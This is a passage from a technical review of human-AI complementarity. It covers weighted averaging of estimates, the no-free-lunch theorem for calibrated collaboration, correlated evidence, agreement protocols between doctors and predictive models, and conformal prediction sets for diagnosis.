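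The benefit of combining is harder to see when the starting odds are even and a study records only labels. Suppose the radiologist estimates a 70% chance of cancer and the AI estimates 20%. The combined odds are 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, a probability of about 37%, so the label is "benign". When the labels disagree in this setting, multiplying the odds always gives the label of the more confident party, which a selector could also have returned. But the combined probability adds information, and someone deciding whether to order a biopsy might well treat a 37% chance of cancer differently from a 20% one.

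### The best weight for two estimates

For quantities such as prices or tumour sizes, the usual way to combine is a weighted average. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives the best weight when the loss is the squared error. Write h for the person's estimate, a for the AI's and y for the truth, and let w be the weight on the person, so that the joint output is w·h + (1 − w)·a. Summing over all cases, define

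A = Σ(h − a)², B = Σ(h − a)(a − y), C = Σ(a − y)².

The total squared error of the average is then Aw² + 2Bw + C. This is a parabola in w with its lowest point at w = −B/A. If that value is negative, the best weight is 0, and if it is above 1, the best weight is 1.

Two cases are enough to show the formula at work.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 100 | 200 | |
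| **Person** | 110 | 190 | 200 |
| **AI** | 96 | 212 | 160 |
| **Best average** | 102.6 | 201.6 | 9.4 |

The differences between person and AI are 14 and −22, so A = 196 + 484 = 680. The AI's errors are −4 and 12, so B = 14 × (−4) + (−22) × 12 = −320. The best weight on the person is 320/680, or about 0.47. This weighted average has a summed squared error of about 9, compared with 160 for the better party alone. Always picking the closer estimate, which requires knowing the truth, would give 96 and 190, with a summed squared error of 116. The weighted average therefore has a lower error than any method that picks one of the two estimates in each case.

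If the AI's estimates are instead 104 and 188, its errors are the same size as before but have opposite signs, so its score is still 160. B is now 6 × 4 + 2 × (−12) = 0, so the best weight on the person is zero. Both parties are too high on the first case and too low on the second, and the person misses by more on the first. Averaging removed 94% of the AI's squared error in the previous example and removes none here, even though each party is as accurate as before.

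The formula can be restated using the sum, across all cases, of the person's error times the AI's error. This sum is −160 in the first example and +160 in the second. A weighted average can beat both parties exactly when the sum is smaller than each party's own summed squared error. It can therefore beat both even when their errors point in the same direction.

Researchers need past cases with known answers to set the weight in practice. If they have none, they can weight the two predictions equally. Equal weights are a fair substitute in the first example, where they score 10. In the second example they score 170, which is worse than the AI alone but better than the person alone. Under squared error, an equal average never does worse than the less accurate party, because its squared error in each case is at most the average of theirs.

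Ferrario illustrated the geometry with California house prices. The AI's predictions came from a trained model, and Ferrario constructed artificial human predictions at chosen distances and directions from them. The best weight fell between 0 and 1 only when the human predictions differed from the model's in a direction that corrected its errors, and by a large enough distance. When they differed only slightly in that direction, the best weight was entirely on the human side, because the human predictions were then just improved copies of the model's. Because the human predictions were artificial, the exercise does not test how real people differ from a model.

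When there are three parties, the order of averaging matters. If an expert and an assistant average their estimates equally, and then average the result equally with the AI's, the AI has half of the weight. If the assistant and the AI average first, the expert has half. A hospital that uses equal weights at every step without working out the totals may give one party more influence than it intended. Ferrario proves that adjusting the weights at each step can cancel the effect of the order.

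### People tend to choose

Averaging is simple enough for people to do in their heads, but they often don't. In 2009, the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick studied people who revised numerical estimates after seeing another person's. Participants mostly either picked one of the two estimates or averaged them, and they favoured picking. Most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

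The reason is partly arithmetical. In the first case, the truth is 100 and the estimates are 110 and 96. Someone who picks one at random misses by 10 or by 4, which is 7 on average. The midpoint, 103, misses by only 3, because the errors lie on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. If the estimates are 110 and 104 instead, the midpoint misses by 7, the same as a random pick does on average. The midpoint's error is therefore never larger than the average error of a random pick, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between the two estimates. To do better by choosing, a person has to be good at spotting the more accurate estimate, and the two sources have to differ enough in accuracy for that to matter. Soll and Larrick modeled these two conditions along with a third, how redundant the two opinions are, and found that averaging was more accurate than choosing in a wide range of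 common situations.

The participants weighed opinions from other people, not from an AI. If an AI is far more accurate than its user, choosing one prediction would work better than combining the two, provided the user chooses the AI's. Still, the finding poses a problem for the reliance paradigm, which asks people to choose between the predictions.

### Tests with software doing the combining

Groups of people can outperform their best member, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes this as one motive for bringing AI into human workflows. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied what makes a human-machine pair perform well when software combines their answers. People and image classifiers separately labelled distorted photographs in 16 categories, and the people also rated their confidence. The two sets of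 answers are not directly comparable, because a person reports one label and a rough confidence level, whereas a classifier outputs a numerical score for every label.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same method to language models. The method assumes that each party has an underlying score for every possible label. It uses past cases to estimate how high each party's scores tend to be for correct and wrong labels, how much they vary, and how strongly the human and machine scores are correlated. For language models, the scores come from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The correlation is the important addition to the odds calculation above, because when the scores are highly correlated, a second confident answer probably repeats the first and so counts for less.

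Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a classifier together could beat two people or two classifiers even when one was clearly less accurate than the other, as long as the gap stayed within a limit. That limit varies with the correlation between the two parties' scores, so a weaker partner can be worth adding if it fails on different pictures. The 2022 classifiers and their accuracy figures are long out of date, but the argument about the limit does not depend on them.

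Medical diagnosis is a harder test, because a physician can name almost any disease. In 2025, Zöller and colleagues took 2,133 written case descriptions, for which physicians had supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and obtained diagnoses for the same cases from five language models. The physicians didn't interact with the models, and the researchers merged the lists by rule afterwards. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models, across medical specialties and levels of professional experience. Zöller and colleagues attributed the gain to physicians and models making different errors, since physicians often had the right diagnosis when the models missed it.

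The comparison with groups of only physicians or only models matters because groups tend to outperform their individual members, so beating individuals alone would be little evidence that mixing helps. The result is less informative about one doctor working with one AI system, which is the usual arrangement in a clinic. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and physicians may have less to add to newer ones.

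### When one party is better everywhere

Combining predictions cannot help if the person and the algorithm have no complementary strengths. Kate Donahue, Alexandra Chouldechova and Krishnaram Kenthapadi worked out one version of this limit in 2022. Their framework, as Ferrario summarises it, divides cases into kinds and gives the person, the algorithm and the combined system an error rate on each kind. It assumes that the combined system's error rate on each kind lies between the other two. Under that assumption, complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if each party's error rate is constant across kinds.

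Combining predictions from two parties with different strengths may not beat using one party alone, as the sharp and blurred scans from the deferral example show. The radiologist errs on 26% of sharp scans and the AI on 4%; on blurred scans, the rates are 24% and 36%. Suppose that on each type of scan, a combined system's error rate is a quarter of the way from the better party's rate to the worse party's. It then errs on 9.5% of sharp scans and 27% of blurred ones, or about 18% overall, which beats the AI's 20%. If its rate is instead halfway between theirs, it errs on 15% and 30%, or 22.5% overall, and using the AI alone would be better.

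The impossibility results depend heavily on this assumption, though, because it rules out the cancelling of errors that made the weighted average succeed. Its combined loss of 9.4 was far below both 160 and 200, and nobody had to divide the cases into kinds. The results therefore apply to systems that can at best match the better party on each kind of case, and they leave open what happens when errors cancel within a kind.

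### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask whether calibration is enough to make combining predictions safe. Two or more agents each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". Each agent is calibrated, so when it gives 80%, for example, the answer is "yes" in exactly 80% of cases. A collaboration strategy is a fixed function that takes these probabilities and returns "yes" or "no". Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent in every possible setting with calibrated agents. They call it non-collaborative if it always returns the same agent's answer whenever no agent gives exactly 0% or 100%. If that agent gives exactly 50%, the strategy may return either answer but must always return the same one. They prove that every reliable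 strategy is non-collaborative.

The result is striking because the standard of reliability is very low. Any strategy that gives weight to more than one agent will, in some setting, do worse than every one of them. A constructed set of 100 scans shows how this can happen.

| Radiologist | AI | Scans | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
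| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. The radiologist says 80% on 50 scans, of which 40 are malignant, and 40% on the other 50, of which 20 are malignant. The AI's totals are the same, but the two disagree on 20 scans, all of them benign. If each answers "malignant" above 50%, each gets 70 scans right. Averaging their probabilities gets only 60 right, because the average on those 20 scans is 60%, which makes the joint answer "malignant" every time. Following the more confident party or multiplying the odds gives the same result.

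Calibration doesn't help because it describes each party separately. The radiologist's 80% is accurate across all the scans she gives that number, but none of the ones the AI puts at 40% are malignant. No one could tell this from the two numbers alone. A hospital with records of both parties' predictions would see the pattern and could adopt the rule of calling a scan malignant only if both predictions are 80%. That rule gets 80 scans right, more than either party does alone. The same rule could fail badly in a hospital where the two parties disagree in different ways, which is why the theorem applies to every fixed rule.

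Peng and colleagues point to two features of methods that do work. One is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is more likely right than wrong. Nobody can guarantee independence between a person and an AI system. The second feature is learning from data on both parties' predictions and the outcomes, as learned deferral does. They also find one safe form of collaboration that needs no such data, in which the same agent always decides unless another is completely certain. This is safe because a calibrated agent is always right when it is 100% certain, whatever the others predict. That guarantee doesn't hold even at 95%, so overrides can correct only obvious mistakes.

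The theorem doesn't favor choosing over combining, because picking the more confident party is itself a collaboration strategy. It also covers only accuracy on yes-or-no answers. On the same 100 scans, the squared errors of the averaged probabilities total 19.2, compared with 20 for each party alone. The averaged probabilities are therefore better than either party's, even though the resulting labels are worse. A doctor who uses the probability itself can benefit from averaging, even if it would look harmful in a study that counts only right and wrong labels.

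### When the person and the AI share evidence

The odds calculation requires the two predictions to be independent, but a radiologist and an AI system usually look at the same image. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described above found that radiologists treat an AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own, which economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues built a model that shows when this neglect does damage and how much.

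In the model, the truth is a number, and the person and the AI each average a set of noisy clues about it. The model measures the quality of information by precision, the inverse of variance, so that doubling the precision halves the variance. Let τ0 be the precision of what is known before any clues, τH the precision of the person's evidence and τA that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who neglects the overlap weights everything by its precision, as if all of it were new. With T = τ0 + τH + τA, the expected squared error is

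1/T + 2λτA/T².

The first term is the error the person would make if the evidence really were independent. The second is the error added because the evidence overlaps. Working alone, the person has an error of 1/(τ0 + τH) and the AI has an error of 1/(τ0 + τA).

Comparing these expressions gives the thresholds. If less than half of the AI's evidence is redundant (λ < ½), assistance always helps the person, however weak the AI. If more than half is redundant, assistance helps only when

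τA > (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1),

and a weaker AI leaves the person worse off than no AI at all. The AI alone beats the assisted person once τA exceeds

[τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ.

Complementarity is possible in the range between the two thresholds. That range disappears when λ reaches ½ + τH / (2(τ0 + τH)), which is ¾ when τ0 and τH are both 1.

| Overlap | Assisted person beats person alone | AI alone is best |
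|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | at any AI precision | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | above 0.68 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | too late to beat the AI alone | above 1 |

At an overlap of 0.85, the person should decide alone if the AI is weaker, and the AI should decide alone if it is stronger. At an overlap of 0.67, working together is best only within a narrow range.

These thresholds arise only because the person combines the evidence incorrectly. Suppose all three precisions are 1 and two thirds of the AI's clues are redundant. Either party alone has an expected squared error of 0.50. With the AI's answer, a person who ignores the overlap gets 0.48, while one who weights the answer correctly gets 0.45, more than twice the improvement. A person who combines evidence correctly never does worse for seeing the AI's answer, and the AI alone never does better than the pair. The model therefore supports having software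 combine the predictions, provided that its designers know the overlap.

It is hard to know from two predictions alone how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. Agreement protocols, in which the parties state predictions in turn, are one attempt to draw out what each party knows. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay roughly constant within a field as AI improves. If new systems draw more clues at random from the same pool, they pick up redundant and new ones in fixed proportions. A new sensor or a change in what doctors look at would break this pattern. The model has not yet been tested on data, and Amin and colleagues list measuring the overlap as future work.

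### Correlated errors in forecasting

People often consult a language model on questions where nobody has a record of its accuracy. A scientist, for example, can easily collect a model's forecasts for hundreds of possible experiments and compare them with her own, but she would have to run the experiments to learn how accurate the forecasts are. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask whether she can give the model's forecasts a weight that is certain to help, assuming only that they have at least some minimal connection with the truth.

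If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a small enough weight always helps. If they are positively correlated, a positive weight is guaranteed to help only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise),

where γ is the highest covariance between the two parties' errors that she considers possible, and δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. Suppose δ is 0.5. If 40% of the variation in her forecasts is noise, she can tolerate an error covariance just under 0.2. If she is a better forecaster and only 10% is noise, the limit drops to 0.05. The more skilled she is, the less shared error she can afford. Had she known the AI's accuracy exactly, any new information in its forecasts would have been of use to her.

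Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors on two sets of forecasts. The first set consists of 7,383 human forecasts and forecasts from GPT-5 on 181 ForecastBench questions about future events. In the second, people and GPT-5-mini predicted the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

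The ForecastBench correlation may overstate how far human and AI forecasters share their mistakes. The mean squared error is 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for GPT-5's, but answering 50% to every question would give an error of only 0.25. Errors this large suggest a problem beyond poor judgement, perhaps in how forecasts were matched to outcomes, and that problem could also have inflated the correlation. Yes-or-no events also produce some correlation even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, when an event with a 50% chance happens, everyone who correctly forecast 50% has the same error. The survey experiments probably give a better estimate of how far the mistakes are shared.

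Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models err differently by changing their instructions. Of 12 combinations of instruction and dataset, only one turned the correlation negative. In the survey experiments, an instruction to take a contrarian view moved it from 0.216 to −0.338. This made the model's forecasts less accurate on their own, raising their mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but more useful in combination with the human forecasts. The human forecasts alone, rescaled to fit the outcomes, had an error of 0.00524. Adding the model's ordinary forecasts reduced it to 0.00510, and adding the contrarian ones instead reduced it to 0.00490. The gains are small because the people were much better forecasters than the model here.

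## The case for exchanging predictions until both agree

People who disagree and do not know how much evidence they share often settle it by talking. One gives an estimate, and the other's reaction is informative. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, apply this idea to a doctor and a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor can examine the patient and notice things that are hard to enter in a database, such as a reaction to touch. The doctor is therefore sometimes right to go against the model, even if the model is more accurate on average. Collina and colleagues want the two to arrive at a shared prediction that is more accurate than either one's first prediction, instead of making the doctor either follow the model or ignore it.

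### Agreement between perfect reasoners

The idea goes back to a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start from the same correct prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that if their new estimates are common knowledge (each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end), the estimates must be equal. For example, if one doctor says 70% and a colleague hears this but still says 40%, the first doctor learns that her colleague has strong evidence for a lower estimate, so she has reason to lower her own. The two doctors cannot keep disagreeing if both reason this way.

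Common knowledge is the limit of an endless exchange of predictions, but in 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people agree after a finite number of rounds if the world has finitely many possible states. The number of rounds depends on the number of states, which is enormous for a real patient. In 2005 Scott Aaronson removed that dependence by requiring only approximate agreement. The two people need at most on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages for their estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however complicated the evidence.

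These results are hard to use in a clinic because a doctor and a model do not share a correct prior, and exact Bayesian updating is often infeasible even for a computer. The number of steps in Aaronson's method for simulating it grows faster than exponentially as the tolerance ε shrinks. Collina and colleagues keep the limit on messages but no longer require perfect reasoners.

### One conversation per patient

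Their protocol works as follows.

1. A new patient arrives. The model receives the medical record, and the doctor examines the patient. Neither sees the other's evidence.
2. The model states a probability that the patient has the disease.
3. The doctor replies with her own probability.
4. If the two latest numbers differ by less than the tolerance ε, the conversation ends and the last number is the joint output. Otherwise the model states a new number, then the doctor does, and so on.
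5. After the conversation, both learn whether the patient had the disease, and the next patient arrives.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points and the patient has abdominal pain. The model predicts 40%. The doctor presses on the abdomen, sees the patient wince, and predicts 70%. The model then revises its prediction to 62%, which is within 10 points of the doctor's, so the exchange ends. Neither the doctor nor the model started at 62%, so this is not reliance in the narrow sense. The doctor never had to describe the wince, which the model could not have used anyway.

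The model can arrive at 62% through simple bookkeeping. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that records outcomes separately for each round and each range of the doctor's last number. If 62% of the patients for whom she said about 70% in round two turned out to have the disease, the algorithm predicts roughly 62%. It works with any existing model and leaves that model's first prediction unchanged. After that first prediction, the basic version uses only these records, not the patient's data.

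### Conversation calibration

The theorems require both parties to meet a condition called conversation calibration. For the doctor, this means that her probabilities must match the observed frequencies for each value of the model's last prediction, not just overall as in ordinary calibration. Among patients for whom the model has just predicted 40% and the doctor replies 70%, 70% must have the disease. Among those for whom the model has just predicted 90% and she replies 70%, the share must also be 70%.

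For the model, the condition is that in every round in which it speaks, and for every pair of values v and v′,

Σ [m = v] · [d = v′] · (m − y) = 0

where m is the model's prediction in that round, d is the doctor's in the round before, and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Each square bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all cases whose conversation lasted until that round. The doctor's condition is the same with the roles reversed. In practice, Collina and colleagues sort the other party's numbers into ranges and allow a small error.

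In the example of 100 constructed scans where averaging failed, the radiologist is calibrated in the ordinary sense. But none of the ten scans that she rates at 80% and the AI rates at 40% is malignant, so she violates conversation calibration if she answers 80% after the AI predicts 40%. She would see the mistake in a record of past outcomes.

Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than full Bayesian rationality. A perfect Bayesian is right on average given the patient's evidence and everything either party has said, while conversation calibration only requires a party to be right on average given its current prediction and the other party's latest one. If each prediction falls into one of ten ranges, there are 100 combinations to check in each round, whereas a conversation of six messages could go a million different ways. The condition also doesn't require a prior or any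 assumption about how cases arise. Collina and colleagues prove that a Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it however the other party behaves, up to a small error that vanishes over many cases.

### Why disagreement has to end

Take 100 patients for whom the model has just said 40% and the doctor now says 70%. If she is conversation-calibrated, 70 of them have the disease. The summed squared error is

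- for the model's 40%: 70 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.4² = 30
- for the doctor's 70%: 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21

The error falls by 9, which is 100 times the square of the 0.3 gap between the two numbers. The same happens when a calibrated model answers the doctor.

With a tolerance of 0.1, every reply that continues the disagreement therefore lowers the squared error in that conversation by at least 0.01. While at least 10% of conversations are still going, the average squared error across all conversations falls by at least 0.001 per round. The average squared error of a probability lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1,000 such rounds. By then, at least 90% of the conversations have ended in agreement.

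This is the informal bound of 1/(ε²δ), where δ is the share of conversations that may run longer. The formal theorem allows for imperfect calibration:

K ≤ 1/(ε²δ − β)

Here K is the number of rounds, and β is a calibration error term that shrinks as cases accumulate. Once β is no more than half of ε²δ, the bound is at most 2/(ε²δ), or 2,000 rounds with these numbers. By the same theorem, if at least a share δ of conversations reach round k, the average squared error in that round is at least k(ε²δ − β) lower than that of either party's first stated predictions. By round 20 that would be an improvement of at least 0.01.

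The 2,000 rounds are an upper limit, not an estimate of how long a typical conversation would last. The calculation assumes a starting average error of 1, which only someone who is always certain and always wrong would have. Answering 50% every time gives an error of 0.25, and starting from that error lowers the limit to 500 rounds. Larger disagreements also reduce the error faster, so there can be fewer of them. The theorem does not rule out 50 rounds per patient, though, and even that would be far too many for a doctor.

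The amount of past experience needed may be a bigger obstacle. If both parties use the algorithm to become calibrated, the bound is guaranteed once they have seen on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases.

| Tolerance | Conversations that must end in agreement | Rounds, at most | Cases, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 2,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.2 | 90% | 500 | 16 million |
| 0.2 | 80% | 250 | 2 million |

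A doctor who saw 10,000 patients a year would need 100,000 years to see a billion. The billion is also a worst-case figure, which allows for cases that may arrive in any order and follow no stable pattern. Someone who is already well calibrated would need far fewer. Two Bayesians with the same correct prior need no past cases, and they agree on their first patient within 3,000 messages with 90% probability.

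### Exchanging recommendations instead of numbers

Doctors may find it easier to recommend a treatment than to state a new probability every round. In a second version of the protocol, each party names only the action it predicts is best, such as operating, ordering a scan or sending the patient home. The conversation ends when, by each party's own predictions, the other's action is nearly as good as its own. With a tolerance of 0.1, a doctor who values operating at 0.70 and a scan at 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, accepts the model's recommendation of a scan. In this version, the calibration condition requires each party's underlying predictions to be right on average for every pair of actions that the two recommend.

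The informal bound is now 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds at the earlier settings, and the formal bound is 101. The bound is lower than for numerical predictions because each unresolved case raises the value of the chosen action by at least ε, whereas with numbers the error might fall by only ε². It also doesn't grow with the number of possible diagnoses, while the bound for exchanging probabilities is five times as high for five diagnoses as for one.

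Faster agreement is not always better, because a recommendation can hide what the other party needs to know. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) construct an example in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. In everyday terms, Alice and Bob have to say whether an event will occur, and three fair coins determine its probability. Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second. The probability starts at 50%. The first coin raises it by 20 points on heads and lowers it by 20 on tails. The second coin then moves it by 15 points and the third by 10, each in the same direction as the previous move on heads and in the opposite direction on tails.

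Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, Alice says 70%. Bob knows that the second move is downward, so he says 55%. Alice can work out his coin from this number, and she knows that the third move is also downward, so she says 45%. The best answer is therefore "no". If they exchange only answers, Alice says "yes", Bob says "yes" because 55% is still more than half, and they agree. Alice never learns how Bob's coin landed. Over all possible tosses, the answer they agree on differs from the best one a quarter of the time.

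### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Even exchanging probabilities can fail to reveal what the parties know. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the two bits differ. Whatever Alice's bit is, Bob's differs from it half the time, so she says 50%. Bob says 50% for the same reason, and because they agree, they stop. Both are calibrated and perfectly rational, yet their prediction is no better than a guess. If they had shown each other their bits, they would have known the answer.

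Agreement can also waste the doctor's evidence. If the model is calibrated, a doctor who merely repeats its number satisfies conversation calibration, but the conversation ends immediately and her examination contributes nothing. If she would have been more accurate alone, the pair does not achieve complementarity. The accuracy theorem does not prevent this, because it compares the agreed number with the doctor's first *stated* number, which she gives after hearing the model's.

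*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition, called no conversation swap regret, that stops a party from merely repeating the other's prediction. The condition again groups cases by a party's current prediction and the other's previous one. In every group, the party's predictions must be at least as accurate as those of the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use the party's own evidence.

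In the constructed example, the AI predicts a 40% chance of malignancy for each of 50 scans, and 20 of them are malignant. A radiologist who repeats 40% for all 50 is calibrated and has a summed squared error of 12. None of the ten scans she would have put at 80% is malignant. If she predicted 0% for those ten and 50% for the other 40, her error would be 10. If her class of rules includes that rule, repeating the AI's number no longer meets the condition, even though it is calibrated.

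A different kind of condition, called weak learning, restricts the problem itself. It requires that whenever some rule using both parties' evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's evidence also beats it, if only slightly. The two-bit example fails this condition because a rule that sees both bits is always right, but no rule that sees only one bit does better than 50%. The guarantee therefore does not cover such problems.

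Risk scores that add up points do satisfy the condition. Suppose a score adds points from the doctor's examination to points from the medical record, and the total helps predict the disease. Then at least one of the two subtotals must help predict it by itself, because if neither were correlated with the disease, their sum would not be correlated with it either.

When both conditions hold and the permitted length of conversations grows slowly as cases accumulate, the final predictions become at least as accurate on average as the best joint rule in the chosen class. For additive scores, the pair does about as well as the best additive score computed from all the evidence, although neither party sees the other's evidence. This guarantee is much stronger than agreement alone, but its value depends on the chosen class. In the two-bit example, the best additive score is 50% every time, so the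 pair can match it without using any evidence.

*Collaborative Prediction* also shows why combining two predictions once may not be enough. It constructs a problem in which the best rule for each party and the best joint rule are all linear, yet no formula applied to the two parties' separate best predictions is as accurate as the joint rule. The separate predictions omit information that successive replies could recover. The no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues covers only fixed functions of two predictions made once, so it does not apply to this interactive protocol. However, the protocol's success is also partly due to learning the outcome after each case, which Peng and colleagues had already identified as a way to make combining work.

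### Whether people meet the conditions

The algorithm makes the model conversation-calibrated whatever the doctor does, but nothing guarantees that the doctor will be. If only the model meets the condition, its replies are still, on average, at least about as accurate as the doctor's predictions that they respond to. But the doctor's next prediction can undo the gain, and the two may never agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which extends the theory to parties without a common prior, also warns that agents who do not reason as Bayesians may never agree.

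Research gives some reason to doubt that people would satisfy conversation calibration. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues counted evidence they shared with the AI twice. A radiologist who does this violates conversation calibration because, for example, she answers the AI's 80% with 94% when the evidence justifies only 80%. Doctors who learned the truth after every case might correct this error over time, as the protocol assumes. But in a clinic, they may learn the truth months later, or only for patients who have a biopsy.

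*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) comes closer to the protocol. Participants made a guess, saw the AI's confidence as a single number, and guessed again, but the AI never replied to the second guess. When the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own, participants seemed to have more room to improve their guesses, although the AI misled them in some games. The researchers hypothesize that with more games, people could learn when to trust their own confidence and when to trust the AI's.

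As of October 2026, no known experiment has had people and an AI system exchange predictions under these rules until they agreed. Experiments with free conversation test the theorems only if both parties also state a prediction in every round and stop by a fixed rule.

### A test on pairs of AI agents

Shi and colleagues came closest to a working version, though they tested pairs of AI agents without any people. Each agent saw a six-by-six maze with half of the squares hidden, and together the two views showed the whole maze. The agents took turns for four rounds, sending either a single next move or a probability for each possible move. The last sender's preferred move then counted as the joint decision.

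Small neural networks trained for the task solved a larger share of mazes from round to round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. Shi and colleagues then distorted the probabilities by misstating the sender's confidence and by pulling each message towards the previous speaker's, and performance collapsed as the rounds went on. A correction that used both the current and previous messages recovered nearly all of the loss.

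Four general-purpose language models did less well. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, stating probabilities worked about as well as stating moves, or worse, and for GPT-4.1-mini it helped only slightly. Shi and colleagues then used 100 other mazes to learn how to correct each model's stated probabilities. After four rounds, the corrected messages led to at least twice as many solved mazes as the uncorrected ones.

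Better communication may account for only part of this gain. The mazes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. Sending more information did not help. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano passed on its full response instead of probabilities, the pair solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when given the whole maze.

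The distortions in this experiment resemble two familiar human ones, overconfidence and deference to the previous speaker. Software could in principle correct a doctor's numbers in the same way. For example, the model might predict an 80% chance of disease and the doctor might answer with 94%. If the disease was present in 80% of her past cases with this pair of predictions, the model could treat her 94% as 80%, and she would not have to be calibrated herself. For the coin example, Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction recovers the right probability as long as different beliefs always lead to different reports. It would not work for a doctor who always repeats the model's number, because her answers would contain no information about her own evidence.

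## The case for advice that is not a single answer

A radiologist whose AI system tells her only "metastasis" can accept or reject the answer, but she learns little that would help her think about the case. Agreement protocols keep the single answer but let both her and the system revise it. Other systems change the content of the advice, giving her a shortlist of diagnoses, the evidence for and against a diagnosis she has in mind, or a separate opinion on each part of the case.

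Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* that systems built around recommendations often ignore how the person reasons, so people either follow the suggestions too readily or disregard them. People often leave the choice more open when they advise each other. Kang and colleagues analysed 955 Korean conversations about food and travel, and almost half of the suggestions narrowed the choice to a few options, such as pizza or pasta. But these choices have no correct answer, so the conversations cannot show whether a shortlist makes decisions more accurate.

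### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of candidate answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. For example, a hospital might want its lists to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which works with any classifier that scores each possible answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure.

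1. The hospital collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses.
2. For each case, it records the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis.
3. It ranks these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Say this is 12%.
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the classifier gives at least 12%.

If the new patient resembles the past ones, the probability the classifier assigns to the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore ranks in the first 90 places, and meets the cut-off, 90% of the time. This holds for any classifier, but a bad one produces longer lists.

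For one liver lesion, the classifier might give 50% to metastasis, 40% to abscess, 8% to hemangioma (a benign tumour of blood vessels) and 2% to cyst. The list is then "metastasis, abscess". If it gave 95% to metastasis, the list would contain only metastasis. The length of the list therefore shows the radiologist how uncertain the classifier is.

The 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists could contain the correct answer for 95% of 80 easy patients and only 70% of 20 hard ones. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold within particular groups, such as the cases with long lists.

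### Choosing from the list

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports the largest early test with people. In it, 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers while labeling photographs in 16 categories. In the strict version they had to choose from the list, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and give a label outside it. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

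People were more accurate in the strict version at every competitive list setting, even though it guarantees a mistake whenever the list omits the correct answer. The strict version spares people from judging when to distrust the list, which the experiments on appropriate reliance suggest they do badly. The final answer can differ from both the person's first thought and the classifier's top choice, so using a strict list is not reliance in the narrow sense. But when the list has only one entry, the classifier in effect makes the decision.

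Designers have to choose how long the lists should be. Longer lists are more likely to include the correct answer, but they also include more wrong ones. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed an algorithm that tries different settings on real users to find the one that makes them most accurate. To learn faster, it assumes that anyone who picks the correct answer from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that contained it. Consistent with this, their participants were more accurate on average with shorter lists, except on very easy pictures. No experiment can check the assumption for an individual, because someone who has answered a question with one list can't answer it afresh with another.

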